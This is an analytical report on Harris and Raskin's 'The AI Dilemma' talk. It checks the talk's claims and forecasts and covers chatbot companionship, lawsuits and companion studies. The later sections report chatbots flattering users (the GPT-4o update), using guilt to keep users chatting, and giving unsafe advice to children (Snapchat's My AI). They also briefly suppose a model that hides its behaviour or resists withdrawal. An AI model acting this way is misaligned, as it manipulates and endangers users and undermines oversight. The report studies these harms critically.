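The researchers in the survey were guessing about machines that nobody had built, whereas an engineer who gives an aircraft a 10% chance of crashing can point to a cracked wing or a failed test. When Harris spoke of people "boarding" in March 2023, he was talking about companies that put language models into Windows and Snapchat. Nobody in the survey had said that using those products carried a 10% risk of extinction. Harris could have connected the survey to the products by arguing that launching them sped up the race to build more dangerous systems, but he did not make that argument.

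Harris's comparison with boarding a plane leaves out what people would lose by refusing AI. A traveller who stays at home misses only a trip, whereas most of the researchers expected large benefits from AI. A patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation would be a closer comparison. Harris's version also understates the danger, because nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe the way a passenger can refuse to fly.

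The exact percentage matters less than his critics suggest. Roughly one airline flight in several million has a fatal accident. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is one in 263, and no regulator would let an airline fly with that rate of fatal accidents. Harris could have dropped the 10% figure and still made his point, unless Dietterich is right that the numbers measure almost nothing.

### The chemistry claim and Senator Murphy's tweet

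Later in the talk, Harris said that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He said that ChatGPT was better at chemistry than many programs built for it, and that its makers had unknowingly given over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware shop supplies.

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to do so and that it "decided to teach itself". He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready". Gizmodo (2023) reproduced the tweet and the reaction to it. Melanie Mitchell told Murphy that every sentence was incorrect, and Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation.

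The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* traced the tweet to Harris and Raskin's presentation, citing an unnamed source with close knowledge of the matter. The link is likely, since the tweet's wording fits the presentation and the two men had given it in Washington, but it depends on that one source.

Murphy complained that experts were trying to "terminology shame" politicians away from regulation, and said he had been using shorthand. Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, wrote that his response upset her, because she and many of his other critics wanted the same transparency from AI companies as he did. She regretted her tone but stood by her correction. ChatGPT has no inner agent that decides to study, and its training data contained a lot of text about chemistry.

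Harris had told his audience that the models did not have minds or goals of their own. Murphy dropped that caution by saying "decided", although "taught themselves" is easy to misread that way. It would have been accurate to say that OpenAI trained its model to predict text in general and that people found out afterwards how much chemistry it could do. Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything* attributed such abilities to in-context learning, in which a model uses the text of a conversation to work out a task that nobody trained it for. Vice also quoted scientists who called ChatGPT's chemistry "superficial and often wrong".

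Harris did not name his evidence. It may have been *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (2024), which Kevin Jablonka, Berend Smit and colleagues had first posted that February. They found that GPT-3 could match or beat specialised software at predicting the properties of molecules and materials when data was scarce. But they had first trained it further on chemical examples, so if this was Harris's source, chemists had taught the model its chemistry.

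The scientists' verdict is now out of date. Mirza and colleagues, writing in Nature Chemistry in 2025, tested language models on more than 2,700 questions and gave some of the same questions to chemists. The best models scored higher on average than the best chemists, though they still failed at some basic tasks and gave overconfident answers. The claim about nerve gas was wrong for another reason, since knowing a recipe is only part of making a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had its own plant and trained chemists, yet the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure. The worry was still reasonable. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

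### Theory of mind

Raskin made a similar claim about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. He said that GPT had none in 2018, matched a seven-year-old in January 2022 and had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old by that November. These ages match those in a paper that Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, posted in February 2023. Kosinski used a classic test in which, for example, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside before she opens it.

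Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed how fragile this success was. When he made the bag transparent, so that the woman could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. Kosinski then made his test harder by requiring a model to solve several versions of each story, including some in which the character's belief was correct. In the final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the model that had supposedly matched nine-year-olds solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

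Raskin reported Kosinski's first result accurately, but he presented a finding from a preprint only a few weeks old as established fact. He was right that the ability was growing. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did as well as adults or better at spotting false beliefs and hints, though it had trouble recognising when a speaker had unintentionally said something hurtful. Psychologists still disagree about whether good scores mean that a model represents other minds or has learned patterns that give the same answers, but a fraudster could use a chatbot to manipulate people in either case.

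### Abilities that appear suddenly

Raskin also said that as developers make a model larger, it keeps failing at arithmetic until, "boom", it succeeds, and that no one can predict when. Researchers call abilities that appear this way "emergent abilities". These matter more to his argument than the chemistry does, because a company that cannot predict what its next model will do has a strong reason to test it before release.

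In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from the way researchers mark the test. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If only a perfect answer gets credit, the score is that probability raised to the fifth power.

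| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, while in the right column it seems useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

Raskin could reply that people need the whole answer to be right. A program written to attack an email server either works or doesn't, so the right-hand column is what matters for safety. Later work also found that scoring doesn't fully explain some of the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a certain point, even when answers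 can earn partial credit. Developers can now forecast a model's average performance fairly well but still have trouble predicting which tasks it will master.

Raskin said that models trained to answer questions only in English had begun to answer them in Persian. Techdirt criticised a similar story from Google, about a model that supposedly learned Bengali without training, because its training data had contained Bengali. Raskin's example was sounder because he had told his audience that the models had already read many languages. Researchers were surprised that a skill practised in one language carried over to another.

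Harris exaggerated when he said there was "no research" on how to keep AI aligned with human wishes in the long term. In 2018, OpenAI researchers including Christiano had proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Harris could have raised alarm accurately by saying that no one had shown such methods would work on very capable systems.

### Forecasts about society

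Raskin's best-known forecast was that 2024 would be "the last human election". He meant that candidates would then become figureheads and the side with more computing power would win, not that an AI would become president. He expected AI to write and test messages for every voter and to run bots that befriend people for years to persuade them. Nobody can test the literal forecast until 2028, but there is some early evidence.

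AI played a small part in the 2024 elections. In January, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But after that year's major elections, Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on its platforms.

Persuasion technology has developed more as Raskin expected. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. But the participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most voters would avoid.

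*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) tests the details of the forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British people discuss political issues with 19 different models. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, although Tristan Harris had warned of "perfectly personalized narratives". Training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect, and could make a small model that anyone can download rival a leading commercial one. So computing power may not decide elections, since both sides can use a small model. The most persuasive models also made more false claims, which is a danger whichever side wins.

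Raskin's second forecast was for an earlier date, 2023, which he called "the year that all content-based verification breaks". He meant that nobody would be able to trust a voice, a face on a video call or a picture of an identity card. The attacks he described did happen. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants were deepfakes. But some banks were still accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity in July 2025, when Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" that method.

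Raskin's forecast was wrong about the year and about "all". Banks rarely rely on a voice alone. They also check passwords, devices and spending patterns, so a thief who can copy a voice gets past only one of several checks. Raskin was right about what the technology could do, but he assumed that institutions would collapse as soon as it could do it.

### Forecasts about the technology

Harris and Raskin were much more accurate when they said that even experts underestimate AI. They cited a 2021 forecasting contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to solve 52% of a set of competition mathematics problems after four years. AI passed 50% in about one year. Raskin then overestimated AI, predicting that it would probably score 100% in 2023. The best published result that year was about 84%, and models came close to 100% in late 2024.

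In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of newer forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven the month before, although nobody had formally validated the result yet. He also wrote that it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

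Experts have not always been too cautious. Grace and colleagues compared their surveys with one from 2016 and found that researchers had moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks, which suggests that progress on those tasks had at first disappointed them. AI also improved unusually fast during the period Todd covers. Still, that progress would have badly surprised anyone who relied on the expert consensus of 2023, but not anyone who relied on Harris and Raskin.

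Todd found one area where most forecasters were right. They had expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and the effect has been small. The talk was right about how fast AI would improve but wrong about how fast society would change in response.

### Panic and "criti-hype"

Weiss-Blatt's larger charge is that the talk reused the methods of *The Social Dilemma*. The film used actors to play the algorithm as men in a control room manipulating a teenager. In the talk, Harris and Raskin drew AI as a monster behind a friendly face and called the new models "Gollem-class AIs", a pun on an abbreviation of "generative large language multimodal models" and the golem, the clay creature of Jewish folklore. She wrote that both the film and the talk portrayed machines as having almost godlike power over people, and called this Harris's "Panic-as-a-Business". She also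 recalled that he had told *60 Minutes* in 2022 that outrage and inflammatory language get more shares online.

Calling this a "business" is unfair to a nonprofit if it means that Harris exaggerated for money, and Weiss-Blatt offers little evidence that he did. But campaigners also compete for attention. Fewer people would share the sentence "The median researcher gives a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction" than a picture of a crashed plane, although the sentence is closer to the evidence. An organisation that wants to warn the public faces some of the same pressure that Harris identified at YouTube, and he seems to have given in to it when he cited the survey.

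Sociologists use "moral panic" for a public reaction out of proportion to the threat. One of many examples is from 1941, when the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. But a critic needs an independent measure of the threat to call a reaction disproportionate, and nobody has one for advanced AI. Frightening language is evidence of the speaker's methods, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

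"Criti-hype" is a more precise accusation. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into warnings. A critic who says that Facebook can control people's minds, for example, repeats what Facebook would like its advertisers to believe. Weiss-Blatt applied the word to AI, and other critics in 2023 made the same point without using the word. The linguist Emily Bender told The Daily Beast that companies such as OpenAI would rather have politicians worry about sentient machines than regulate data and automated decisions.

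The accusation implies that the boasts are false, but those about AI's abilities turned out to be closer to the truth than the critics' claims. Bender told Gizmodo that such systems imitate human communication but do not understand language, "much less reason". Her claim is hard to maintain about software that has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Vinsel's idea applies better to claims about AI's power over people. Raskin predicted that AI would become "better than any known human at persuasion", that compute would drive elections and that institutions would break. In all three predictions, he assumes that a capable system has power over people as soon as it exists.

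### Which errors matter to the race

Two years after the tweet, Perrigo (2025) wrote about Murphy again in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quoting an essay in which the senator accused AI companies of being "in a race to deploy consumer-facing, job-killing AGI". That accusation doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT taught itself chemistry. Neither do the talk's premises about competition, which depend on what companies gain by moving first. Harris and Raskin used chemistry and theory of mind to show that the technology was powerful, and better evidence has replaced both examples.

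The survey doesn't show that a race exists either. It could even be evidence against one, because in the earlier example of two laboratories, each becomes careful if it fears a shared disaster enough. But that depends on what the people who run the laboratories believe, and AI Impacts had surveyed researchers who had published conference papers. Harris needed the figure to show how much was at stake, and a median of 5% would have been enough for that.

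The dispute over emergent abilities bears more directly on the Center's argument. If developers could predict everything a new model would do, they could release it quickly without being reckless. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that part of the surprise comes from how researchers measure abilities, so better measurement can make quick releases less dangerous. Enough surprises remain to justify testing models before release.

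The mistaken forecasts about society do the most damage to Harris and Raskin's argument, because they used the speed of the coming harm to argue that governments had to act before AI became entangled with everything else. If institutions come under strain for years before they fail, governments have more time to learn which harms are real and write rules that fit them. That weakens the case for slowing every public release in 2023. The extra time helps much less against a race to develop AI, where the forecasts that matter are about the technology, and those have mostly come true early.

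## Chatbots and the "race to intimacy"

In "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin made a prediction about chatbots that has held up better than most of their others. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Harris said that companies would compete "to have an intimate spot in your life", and he mentioned Replika, an app that offers people an artificial best friend. Raskin called this the "race to intimacy". He said that social media companies had raced to the bottom of the brain stem, and that the winner now would be whichever chatbot had "that primary intimate relationship in your life".

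Intimacy is harder to divide among companies than attention, because people can scroll through several apps in an evening but few have several closest confidants. A company whose chatbot becomes a user's closest confidant also learns things the user would never post, and the user is likely to trust its advice. By 2025 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) was describing the race as already under way, calling it one "for our affection and even our intimacy".

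Raskin expected companies to win the race to intimacy with a method he called AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Two AI systems would each get a secret topic and try to make the other praise that topic, and they would repeat this until they could persuade better than any human. "AlphaFlirt" would train systems to win affection in the same way. No company is known to have built a companion this way. The flattery that caused trouble in 2025 had a simpler source, users' ratings of answers.

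### The Snapchat test

In late February 2023 Snapchat gave its paying subscribers My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that could sit at the top of a user's friends list. On the day of the talk, Raskin opened it and pretended to be 13. He wrote that a man 18 years older, whom he had met on Snapchat, was taking him on a surprise trip out of state. My AI answered that this sounded like a lot of fun. When he said they were discussing sex, it mentioned being ready and staying safe, then suggested candles and music, and it never warned him about the man.

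In *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children*, a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, Harris (2023) added that the chatbot had explained how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. He called such answers the cost of the "Race to Recklessness". Senator Michael Bennet (2023) cited the post in a letter to technology companies that month. In a separate test, My AI told a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis, according to The Irish Times' *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot* (2023).

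In the talk, Harris said that about 100 million Snapchat users were under 25, which made the immediate exposure sound larger than it was. He clarified in a post the next day that only the app's 2 million subscribers had My AI. But he expected a wider release, and Fortune (2023) reported in April that Snap was opening the chatbot to everyone, less than two months after its launch. Snap said in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that it had begun to give the chatbot each user's age. Later, reviewers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, could still easily get similar advice from the chatbot.

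A few conversations steered by one adult can't show how often children received such answers, but even one is enough to show that a safeguard was missing. The test is better evidence of a race to deploy than of a race to intimacy, because Snap gained nothing from the advice about candles, just as Microsoft gained nothing when Bing's chatbot professed its love to a reporter. The race to intimacy shows in the product's design. Harris pointed out that My AI always replies, even after a child's friends have stopped replying at ten at night.

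### How approval becomes flattery

Like a social media company, a chatbot company can start by measuring its number of daily or monthly users and the length of their sessions. A parent suing Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, listed these measurements in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Chatbots also let people rate each answer. OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users, then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and their patterns of use.

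Developers can feed those ratings back into training as a reward signal, which makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If people rate agreement highly, the model becomes more agreeable even though nobody set that as a goal. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering model more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that removes flattery may lose customers to one that keeps it.

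An example with invented numbers shows how flattery can appear abruptly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.80 on the developer's own measure of quality and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. If training weights the thumbs-up rate by *w* and quality by 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.80 − 0.20*w* overall and the flattering one 0.60 + 0.15*w*. The honest answer scores higher until *w* reaches about 0.57, above which training favours flattery on every question of this kind.

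Something similar happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI released an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward, and the model began to praise even foolish plans. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. According to The Decoder, some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted its positive user tests. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was withdrawing the update, only days after releasing it to a product with 500 million weekly users.

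Nobody had to intend the flattery, just as nobody has to intend the result of an A/B test between blue and green buttons. A platform in ruthless competition for approval would be expected to keep a model that users rated highly, but OpenAI withdrew this one because public ridicule made its flattery a liability. Milder flattery might not have attracted that attention.

### Why a companion is hard to leave

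Memory gives a chatbot an advantage that a rival can't quickly match. After six months of hearing about someone's divorce, it can refer to the lawyer and the children by name, while a new chatbot has to ask. A persona also makes leaving harder, because people can miss a familiar voice and manner in a way they don't miss a search engine. An essay in Persuasion describes chatbots that try to "get you" better than any competing chatbot, or perhaps any human. Memory may also worsen flattery, though OpenAI said it had seen this only in some cases and had no evidence of a general effect.

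In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, but users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Psychiatric Times (2026) described the grief of users who felt they were losing "the only 'person' who listens".

People stay with a companion chatbot because of their history with it rather than because their friends use it, so a user can leave without persuading anyone else to. That makes the race to intimacy less of a collective trap than social media. A right to move one's chat history to another company would make leaving somewhat easier, but it would do little for someone who has become attached to a particular character.

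### How chatbots differ from feeds

A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription spends more money the longer people talk, because every answer uses computing power, whereas a social media platform earns more from extra time on its feed. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 50 cents. The company keeps $15 if the subscriber talks for ten hours and loses $5 if they talk for fifty. Its most profitable subscriber is one who never cancels and rarely logs in. The company therefore gains from attachment that keeps people subscribed, but it has less reason than a social media platform to prolong each visit.

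Most people also want chatbots for something other than company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. Programmers who pay for a chatbot to help them write working code have good reason to cancel if it praises code that has bugs. But ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% is roughly 340 million personal messages a week.

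Advertising brings the chatbot business closer to Facebook's. In 2024 Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling", yet OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States the next month, on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI and wrote in the New York Times that it was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to weaken those rules later. Its rival Anthropic was, for the moment, competing by showing restraint. It promised to keep its own chatbot free of ads and mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in Super Bowl commercials.

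Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, longer use gives it more chances to show ads. The company already tracks patterns of use in its tests. A firm can track such figures without trying to raise them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is trying to.

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a flattering one mostly affects its user and the people close to that user. The claims about social media and polarisation therefore have no close counterpart. But a chatbot can respond directly to what a distressed person has just written, in private, at any hour. Its maker also has a full record of the conversation and can build software to detect the distress, which makes a failure to act harder to excuse.

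### The lawsuits and CHT's part in them

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes him as having become dependent on the app's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let almost all her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others without admitting liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

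The founders had left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had built, so Google's caution did not keep the technology off the market. Google rehired both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for homework. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept the conversation going while OpenAI's systems flagged more and more of his messages for self-harm. They also accuse the company of rushing GPT-4o to market and of knowing that capturing users' emotional reliance "meant market dominance" (quoted from the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes). OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for Adam's death.

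The Raines' suit is now one of 12 that a San Francisco court is handling together. Lawyers described eight of the cases when they asked for this arrangement. Five of the eight involve deaths and only two involve minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The oldest person who died was 48. Rules that protect only children would therefore miss many of the alleged victims. The cases are at an early stage, and the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Separately, a federal judge has refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

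States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), these states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependence, much as they argued against Meta.

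CHT helped shape these cases. It advised Garcia's lawyers on the technology and helped them argue that "the race to AGI" had led to Character.AI's dangerous design. In its second *Litigation Case Study*, on OpenAI, CHT said it had helped launch the Raines' suit and had promoted the message that a race for market dominance contributed to Adam's death. The plaintiffs' descriptions of a race therefore do not independently confirm Harris and Raskin's prediction. The chatbot conversations are better evidence, because neither CHT nor the lawyers wrote them.

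CHT's explanation is also weaker for start-ups that sell companionship, which have ordinary commercial reasons to make their characters absorbing even if nobody is trying to build AGI. OpenAI is trying to build it, and the Raines' allegation of a hurried launch fits a race to deploy. No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot helped cause a death, though one has decided whether Instagram and YouTube helped cause Kaley's injuries.

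### Rules for companions

In November 2025, New York began requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law with similar aims took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue. An early draft would also have required companies to take steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision, which addressed the race to intimacy most directly. Reminders can help users who mistake a chatbot for a person, but most people who love a chatbot already know it isn't one.

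Lawmakers also have to decide which products count as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that a separate category for companion chatbots makes little sense for policy, because people also turn to general chatbots for companionship. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT is an example.

In October 2025, facing a growing number of lawsuits, Character.AI went further than the California law requires and announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. It did not wait for its rivals to do the same, which counts against the claim that no company can leave such a race on its own. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had come to depend on its characters.

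### What controlled studies have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest early experiments, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

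Press coverage focused on another result, that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of the design more directly in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). Across trials with 3,532 people, they altered models internally to make them act more or less as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month of use did not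 detectably improve their psychological or social health. This is the best evidence so far for Harris's doughnut story, since people increasingly wanted something they enjoyed less. It is not evidence of serious harm, because a product that doesn't help people may not injure them either.

Other results favour AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use. This is consistent with the four-week trials, because a conversation can ease someone's loneliness for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

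De Freitas and his colleagues also studied how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the chatbots answered more than a third with tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. When the team reproduced these replies in experiments, people stayed and sent up to 14 times as many messages, often out of curiosity or anger rather than pleasure. One of the six apps never used the tactics.

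None of these studies can settle whether chatbots cause suicides, because suicide is too rare to measure in a trial of a few thousand people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in such a large group would die by suicide even if ChatGPT always answered well, and it may have helped others stay alive. But a small flaw in its answers could also reach thousands of people in danger.

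### How good was the prediction?

When ChatGPT was three months old, Harris and Raskin correctly predicted that companies would sell closeness, that their products would flatter people and that many users would become attached. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, cited by Nolan, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. But the prediction was too strong about how central chatbots would become to people's lives. In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions. So far, few people have made a chatbot the primary relationship in their lives, and no company has won the race in Raskin's sense.

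The claim that AI development could end in catastrophe needs evidence beyond users' dependence on chatbots, because that dependence mostly harms users and their families, whereas a loss of control would also harm the company that caused it. In their complaints, eight states accuse OpenAI of manipulating users and also raise the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, but proving the manipulation would not prove that danger.

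The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was a mild case of the failure that safety researchers fear in more capable systems. OpenAI had trained a widely used model to behave in a way the company did not want, and its usual tests had missed the problem. The failure ended within days because the company noticed the flattery and could restore the earlier version. A system that concealed its behaviour, or could prevent its own withdrawal, would be much more dangerous, but the flattery is not evidence that such a system is coming.

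Users' attachment to a model could still make it harder to withdraw. In August 2025, users who loved GPT-4o persuaded OpenAI to bring it back. If a future model proved dangerous, its maker or a government might have to switch it off against the wishes of millions of people who regarded it as a friend.

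## Did the comparison persuade mainstream audiences?

Harris and Raskin believed that public pressure could change the race between AI companies, so their argument could only work if it persuaded a large audience. The size of their audience is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to show that other people adopted their terms, and harder still to show that the comparison with social media, rather than something else, changed anyone's mind about AI.

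### Talks, broadcasts and podcasts

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) counts 3.6 million views for "The AI Dilemma" and calls it one of the most watched presentations on AI risks. That is a lot for an hour-long presentation, although one person can account for several views and many viewers probably left early. Harris's interview on NBC Nightly News may have reached more people in one evening, since the programme then had roughly seven million viewers, but they heard him for only a few minutes. In December 2023, he and Raskin made their case at much greater length on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world.

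Harris also spoke to audiences that seldom overlap. He appeared on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show in 2023 and on the left-wing programme Democracy Now! in October 2026.

Harris's work on social media probably helped him get some of these appearances. The popularity of *The Social Dilemma* (2020) brought CHT's ideas and staff onto The Daily Show, Real Time with Bill Maher and Joe Rogan's podcast, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*. Producers who booked Harris to talk about AI already knew him for his warnings about Facebook. The social media precedent may therefore have helped the AI argument reach people, even if it did nothing to convince them.

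### A "Social Dilemma" for AI

In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews Harris and Raskin, among others. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he and Raskin said they hoped it would do for AI what *The Day After* had done for nuclear war.

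The film exists partly because the comparison persuaded its producers. One of them, Daniel Kwan, had long felt that algorithms were making his work as a storyteller harder, and *The Social Dilemma* made that worry urgent, according to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*. After ChatGPT appeared, Harris approached the producers about generative AI. They watched "The AI Dilemma" and decided to make their next project about AI. Kwan's concern moved from social media to AI, as CHT would have wanted, but he is not typical of the public because he is a filmmaker who already admired Harris.

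Few people saw the film in cinemas. It took $646,020 from 786 American cinemas, about $820 each, on its opening weekend in March 2026, and $1.27 million in all, according to the box-office tracker The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that total represents little more than 100,000 people. Nearly a thousand times as many Americans had watched *The Day After*, by the figure Harris gave in 2023.

Streaming gave *The AI Doc* a second chance to reach a mainstream audience. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced on 15 September that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film conveniently, but that is a potential audience. The film did not make Netflix's list of the ten most watched English-language films for 14–20 September, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million views,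 so *The AI Doc* had fewer than that in its first six days on Netflix.

*The Social Dilemma* reached 38 million households in its first 28 days, according to The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more*, which made it the second most watched documentary in Netflix's history at the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the one for *The AI Doc*. Fortune (2021) explained that Netflix then counted every account that had watched for at least two minutes, whereas it now divides the hours viewed by the length of the film. *The AI Doc* is also unavailable on Netflix in some countries and can be watched on other services. Even so, its first-week viewing did not suggest an audience on the scale of *The Social Dilemma*'s.

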